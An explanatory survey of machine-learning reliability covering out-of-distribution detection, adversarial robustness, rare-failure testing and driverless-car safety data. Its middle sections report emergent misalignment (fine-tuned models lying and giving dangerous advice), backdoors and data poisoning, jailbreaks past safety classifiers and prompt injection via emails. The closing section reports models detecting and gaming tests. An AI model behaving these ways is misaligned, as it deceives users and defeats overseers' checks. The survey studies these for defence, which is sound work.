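A system that can recognise unfamiliar inputs could pass them to a person. One way to detect such inputs is to train an ensemble, a group of models with different random seeds, and check whether the models disagree. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. However, if all the models have learned the same shortcut, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the input would not be flagged.

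A method that needs less computation uses one classifier and treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. To compare detectors, researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure what percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepts. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the confidence method accepted 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

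Newer detectors do much better when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training data. For example, a vehicle shown to an animal classifier is easier to detect than an unknown breed of dog. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) failed to flag 18% of images of textures, but 61% of images from NINCO, a set much closer to the familiar categories. Developers also can't just pick the detector with the best published score, because *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that rankings on one test set do not carry over to others.

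### Agents and robots in 2025 and 2026

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most agents trained in one environment transferred some of what they learned to others. But one agent trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world, got worse at shopping in a simulated online store. Its score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, and it often failed to use valid actions.

A realistic training environment is not necessarily the best one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban prepared agents for simulated science tasks better than training in a more realistic household environment did. The paper recommends training agents with step-by-step reasoning switched on, in environments that contain a lot of information, require planning, and include small random changes.

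Testers can clearly measure the effect of changed conditions on robots because they can move a camera or delay a command by a known amount. Many robots now use models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) tested seven such models in simulation and found that they kept only 50% to 65% of their normal success rate under changed conditions. AVA-VLA succeeded on 95% of normal tasks and CogACT on 94%, but under changed conditions CogACT led by 58% to 50%. Delayed movements did more harm than distracting objects.

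Particular weaknesses can shrink quickly. In October 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that robot models were especially fragile when the camera moved. By November 2026, the model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) scored 94.5% on the LIBERO-Plus camera changes, compared with 97.4% on standard tasks. The paper notes that the model performs better under changes in how a scene looks than under other shifts.

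A small drop in performance is not always a good sign. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), a robot model called ACT did almost as well when random words replaced its instructions. The researchers suspect that it ignores instructions.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change how a language model behaves on subjects unrelated to those examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

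*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how broad the effect was, because the team chose the eight questions after seeing interesting answers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security course, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

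In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced similar behaviour by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Nadaf removed a related set of patterns from a smaller model throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment.

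In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut the misalignment by about half on average. On this account, the effect is ordinary generalisation, and developers could partly predict it before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause as contested, because each explanation rests on different models and data.

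Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared late in training, so by stopping earlier they avoided measurable misalignment while keeping 93% of the learned task on average.

### Prevention and hidden triggers

Other proposed defences include mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. This is meant to make the model associate the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it everywhere. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the method almost eliminated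 emergent misalignment from three sets of harmful examples.

Dubiński and colleagues found that all three defences can leave misalignment that appears only when a question resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when they asked for the answers as Python code. Some misalignment remained under such prompts even after they fine-tuned a model on 10,000 harmless conversations. Wang and colleagues had reported full recovery after about 200 harmless examples, but good answers to standard questions don't rule out misalignment under other prompts.

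Early stopping may have the same weakness. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

After inoculation prompting, even an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training can bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers are prompts that produce internal activity similar to that of the training instruction. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did, so developers could use it to choose which prompts to test before release.

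## Failure under deliberate attack

A low average error offers little protection against attackers, because they search for inputs that make a system fail. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of the slightly altered versions of every photograph. Its average error is 0.1%, but an attacker who can find a mislabeled version of each photograph can raise its error to 100%.

Ordinary image classifiers can fail completely under deliberate attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a leaderboard of networks that researchers have tried to protect. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. A network trained in the ordinary way classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack, is 0.00% when an attacker may change each colour value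 by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as up to 8 steps per colour value. The "max" gives the highest loss the attacker can cause with a change in S. E averages that worst-case loss over all pictures, and the "min" is taken over the weights to make this average as low as possible. Ordinary training uses the same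 formula without δ and the "max". If the loss is low for the worst change in S, it is low for every change in S, so a good solution protects against all attacks within S, including unknown ones.

In one training step, the program takes a batch of labelled pictures and adds a small random change to each. It calculates which way to move each colour value to raise the loss, moves it a little, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues repeated this calculation and adjustment seven times per step for CIFAR-10. The program then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but uses the altered pictures with their original labels. Because the update slightly changes the network, the program searches for new alterations with the next batch.

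This search may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and always ended with similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are hard to find this way. Only a certified bound, a proof that no change below a given size alters the output, could rule them out. A weak search is of little use in training, since networks trained against a quick one-step version, with large changes allowed, had no resistance to the longer search.

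### Why small changes fool networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the data. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and that a small change to the photograph can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts well, even if people cannot see it.

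To test this, they picked a random new class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships. A new network trained only on these pictures still got 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test pictures right, when guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned mostly from the faint patterns. In a harder version, they gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7% right.

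In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with similar results, but also found alterations that do not use such patterns. They checked whether each successful alteration also affected four other copies of the network with different random seeds. An alteration that barely affected the copies had exploited a quirk of one network rather than a pattern in the data. When the limit was 1 step in 255, about 64% of successful alterations exploited such quirks. At the benchmark's limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did, so faint patterns explain nearly all the failures there, at least for the type of network they tested.

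A second explanation is that the training sets are too small. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) stud's two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn to tell the clouds apart with 99% accuracy, but resisting attacks takes roughly √d times as many examples, whatever the learning method. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which would make the factor about 55. Photographs are not simple clouds, but the researchers saw a similar gap in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their network classified essentially every training picture correctly, but only 47% of the test pictures.

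The leaderboard supports this explanation. One large network from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 57.14% when trained only on the standard pictures and 65.87% when trained with extra ones.

The third explanation is that the networks are too small. To resist attacks, a network has to keep every variant of a picture that an attacker is allowed to make on the right side of the boundary between two classes, which makes the boundary more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks to resist attacks, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, although networks of that size could learn to classify unaltered pictures.

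Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related result for many kinds of data. Fitting the data smoothly, so that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, takes about d times as many weights as merely fitting it, where d is the number of values in each input. For 10,000 pictures with 1,000 values each, that could mean 10 million weights instead of 10,000. The theorem gives only a minimum size, so a larger network can still be fragile. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later proofs that cover more kinds of data and the losses commonly used in classification.

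All three explanations can be true at once. The faint patterns explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks. Shortages of data and capacity explain why adversarial training, which penalises the use of those patterns, still leaves many failures on new pictures.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy for the same reason that the outline rule scored below the background rule on the cow and camel photographs. A network that stops using a faint but predictive pattern is safer from an attacker who can reverse the pattern, but it makes more errors on unaltered pictures. But the trade-off depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

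*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 steps, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has larger pictures in many more classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For about half the models, nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact design, so Bunzel used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed.

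Newer robust models lose less ordinary accuracy. The average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, though the best ordinary model reached 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, a 2024 system called MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has a robust accuracy of 69.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 95.19%. Its ordinary accuracy is slightly higher than that of RobustBench's unprotected network but about 4 points below that of the best ordinary classifiers.

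Protection against attackers doesn't necessarily help with natural changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, the unprotected network correctly classified 74.4% of pictures with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help, however, on average across many kinds of noise, blur and weather.

### The CIFAR-10 record

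Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed adaptive ones, in which the attacker designs the attack around the defence. RobustBench therefore combines a standard set of four attacks with any submitted results from adaptive attacks. The table shows how the record has changed, though the 2017 figure comes from Mądry and colleagues' own, less demanding test.

| Year | Highest robust accuracy so far | Ordinary accuracy of that model |
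|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| May 2026 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024. Bunzel reports 75.28% for one 2024 model, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, below the record.

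The record holder comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used in training. For perfect generated pictures, the main formula is:

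loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain however large they became. The team used the fitted laws to choose an efficient combination of N and D and raised the record by almost 3 points.

A training step that searches for a harmful change to every picture takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Training the record model took 300 million generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the scaling laws, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That estimate assumes the training methods of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would require more efficient methods and better network designs, not just more computing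 power.

The same laws predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth viewer, examined the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best model had got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these clearly showed a different one. If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, human accuracy under attack would also be about 90%. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%, so it still fails on about one in five valid pictures. The study is small, but it suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark's definition of a harmless change.

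### Classifiers that guard language models

For a language model, nobody can write down the set S. Users can type anything, and two texts that differ by one word can mean opposite things. Developers can still train a model on known attacks, but finding the worst text is much harder than finding the worst small change to a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether adversarial training is practical for large models, because protecting even CIFAR-10 networks takes so much computation.

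Another approach is to put separate classifiers around the model to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide harmful information despite its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples. They can adapt the classifiers to a new threat by editing the list and retraining. They also included many harmless examples to limit false refusals. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

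At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes:

- One classifier now reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own.
- A cheap classifier screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.
- In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer.

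A probe uses very little compute. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. It also tends to make different mistakes from the more compute-intensive classifier, so the two work better together than two separate language models do. The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Anthropic tested each version by offering rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

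| System | Computing cost, relative to the older classifiers | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the older classifiers, not by the model itself. If the older classifiers added about 23% to the model's compute, the new system adds less than 1%. It refuses 0.05% of requests, which is far below the original system's 0.38% but only slightly below the 0.073% of the older version in the table, and above the rate for two stages without a probe.

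The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up about 3.7 serious weaknesses, but if the attempts were independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards, the questions and the guarded model also changed between tests. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Nobody in the reward programme found such an attack on the two-stage system without a probe either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

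Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the older system. One attack reduced the model's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because attackers could probably find methods that damage the answers less.

### Limits on what untrusted text can trigger

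The classifiers in this test screened for information about weapons, which is harmful whoever receives it. An agent's actions are harder to judge from the text alone, because a command to transfer money looks the same whether the account's owner wanted it or a stranger put it in an email.

An injected instruction is a command that an attacker has placed in a web page, email or file for an agent to read. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text through the same channel, and nothing in its basic design forces it to treat them differently. Training and filters can make the model less likely to obey the attacker, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%.

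A stronger defence is to limit what the agent can do after it has read untrusted text. For example, an email assistant could run inside a program that lets it draft replies to strangers but requires the user's approval before it sends anything or makes a payment. An injected instruction could still spoil a summary or a draft, but it could not move money without the user's approval. Replit's separation of its databases works on the same principle.

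These limits make the agent less useful. If it takes 200 actions a day and needs approval for all of them, the user may start approving without reading. If only 5% need approval, the user makes ten decisions a day, but someone must first identify which actions are dangerous. For this reason, DARPA's *AI Forge*, a US research programme, suggests studying designs that require approval only for high-stakes actions.

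### Data poisoning

An attacker can also interfere before the system is built, through data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into its training data. This may lower the system's accuracy in general or create a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from across the internet, and warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to compromise a model. If the number needed stays constant, a larger training set gives no protection. A hundred harmful files would do the same damage among a billion files as among a million.

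Ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which prompts to try. Some fine-tuned GPT-4o models had a similar weakness, although nobody had planted it to cause harm. They gave misaligned answers mainly when a question resembled their training data.

Developers can limit how much any one file matters instead of trying to find every bad file. One method is to split the training data into 101 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A file in one part can affect only one vote. An attacker who wants to reverse a result of 70 votes to 31 has to change at least 20 votes, and therefore needs harmful files in at least 20 parts. However, each model learns from only about 1% of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. That loss would be too great for a large language model, so its developers rely more on tracking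 where data comes from and on testing for suspicious behaviour.

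## Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

A failure can be too rare to turn up in testing and still happen every day in use. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A service that handles a billion requests a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

### The rule of three

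Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. A single failure during the trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

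The FAA's limit for catastrophic aircraft failures is about one per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that it meets this limit, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

Human drivers kill people much more often than that, so it takes less testing to show that a driverless car is as safe as they are. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much less. They were writing for RAND, a US research organisation, and used the same reasoning in a slightly different form:

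C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

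This is the best case, because it assumes the cars cover the whole distance without a single death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles imperfect cars would need to drive to measure their failure rate, and to show that this rate is 20% below the human rate.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (if no failures occur) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
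| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A smaller improvement takes more driving to prove. A developer would need 215 billion miles to show that driverless cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Releasing the cars early might improve them faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by an immature system could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

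### Three ways around the problem

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, made a similar argument in 1993 about software that controls aircraft and reactors. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests.

Even testing many copies of a program at once can take too long to reveal rare failures. If software is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, that corresponds to an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

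Engineers can also fix each bug they find, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs per second, the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

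The third approach is redundancy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

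Testing also cannot show that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

The argument has an exception for systems that receive few inputs, because the number of inputs matters more than the hours of operation. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to finish testing it to the NASA paper's standard in about 16 months. The exception does not cover flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs every second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify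 software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

### Combining tests with other evidence

These calculations assume that failure-free operation is the only evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini agrees with the RAND conclusion, provided that this assumption holds and that the system and the way people use it stay the same.

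Engineers usually have evidence besides test results, such as design reviews and the record of similar systems. They can use it to set a starting probability, then update that probability with test results. Suppose they are 90% sure before testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. If the alternative is a serious flaw that causes a failure every 100,000 hours, then 500,000 hours without a failure reduce their doubt from 10% to less than 0.1%. If the alternative is a subtle flaw that causes a failure every 100 million hours, the same test results leave their doubt at almost exactly 10%. Confidence that the system has no subtle flaw therefore has to come from the other evidence.

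Engineers can pair a complex controller with a backup that is simple enough to be free of faults, perhaps with the help of formal verification. If the controller fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million. Multiplying the figures is valid only if doubts about one system are unrelated to doubts about the other, and a misunderstood requirement, for example, could affect both. The engineers also need a good reason for the 1 in 1,000 figure, which comes from judging the design rather than counting failures. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

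### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
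| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169.

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in that distance. Even a record of no deaths would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence.

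The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

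The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 incidents across all driverless-car companies, 22% met this standard, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a human driver. The researchers acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

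Waymo deals with unreported crashes differently, by raising the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

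Choosing which drivers to compare the cars with is harder. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it too low a standard. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the other cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has a matching figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

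The comparisons also cover limited conditions. Neither includes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads already mapped. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. Waymo's results are therefore strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate, but not that driverless cars in general do.

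### New software and new cities

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so its data do not meet Strigini's condition that the system stays the same. The pooled data give a good estimate of the service's average effect so far, but a new flaw would take time to show up in them. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence remains valid only while the system and its operating conditions are materially unchanged, and that engineers should repeat the affected tests after each change.

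How quickly a fleet can test a new version depends on the type of failure. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers have a serious-injury crash about every 5 million miles, so a new version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. The fleet can cover that in less than four weeks. The same test for deaths requires 275 million miles, which would take more than a year even if nobody changed the software in that time.

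A new city raises the same problem. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would average about 1.9 over that distance, with a 15% chance of none, so the local record is too short to show that Waymo has fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Most people would still expect it to, but they would be inferring that from its results in other cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate varied by city. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

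A fleet's miles are not fully independent, because all the cars on one software version share its flaws, and a power cut that switches off traffic lights can affect many of them on the same evening. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. After the researchers accounted for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the apparent improvement in Waymo's rate from no change.

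### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Random tests rarely reach the most dangerous conditions, so engineers can create those conditions deliberately. In a simulator, a search program can vary a pedestrian's speed, the rain and the position of parked cars, keep the combinations that bring a self-driving car closest to a crash, and vary them again. It may find in an hour a failure that would take years to appear on the road. But the number of failures it finds doesn't show how often the car would fail in normal driving, because the program deliberately favors dangerous conditions.

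Waymo has used simulation to replay fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These replays show how the software handles situations that are deadly for people, but they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

Importance sampling turns deliberately difficult tests into an estimate of the failure rate. Testers draw situations from a distribution q that contains many dangerous ones, instead of from the distribution p found in normal use. They then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

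failure rate ≈ average of [1 if the system fails, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in a million, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce one such crash. If testers simulate only trips with a hidden pedestrian, 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Multiplying the crash rate in these runs by one in a million gives the rate across all trips, with an error of about 10%. However, the testers have to know how common hidden pedestrians are, and the estimate leaves out every kind of failure they did not think to simulate.

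In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often random input would make a very small language model choose a particular word. They ran each model about 4 billion times to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tried to estimate the same probabilities with only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to the rare word, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, and both worked better than simple sampling. The approach does not carry over directly to a chatbot because nobody can write down the distribution of real users' requests.

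In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than just checking whether it did, and extrapolated from the highest estimates. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer will almost always look safe in a single trial, but that probability is still a warning if it is far higher than for most requests.

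The researchers found that, on a suitably rescaled axis, each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the highest score by about the same amount. If the highest score on that axis is 1 among 100 requests and 2 among 1,000, the forecast for a million is 5. These forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had used to make them, for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test data. A backdoor could break that pattern, because a request with the attacker's trigger may have a very high score while every request without it has a score near zero.

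### Models that recognise tests

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. This holds for a brake in a road test, but a language model can detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or an overly neat task, and these signs can change its output. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. DARPA warns that capable agents can game a test once they detect it, and that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict performance in real use.

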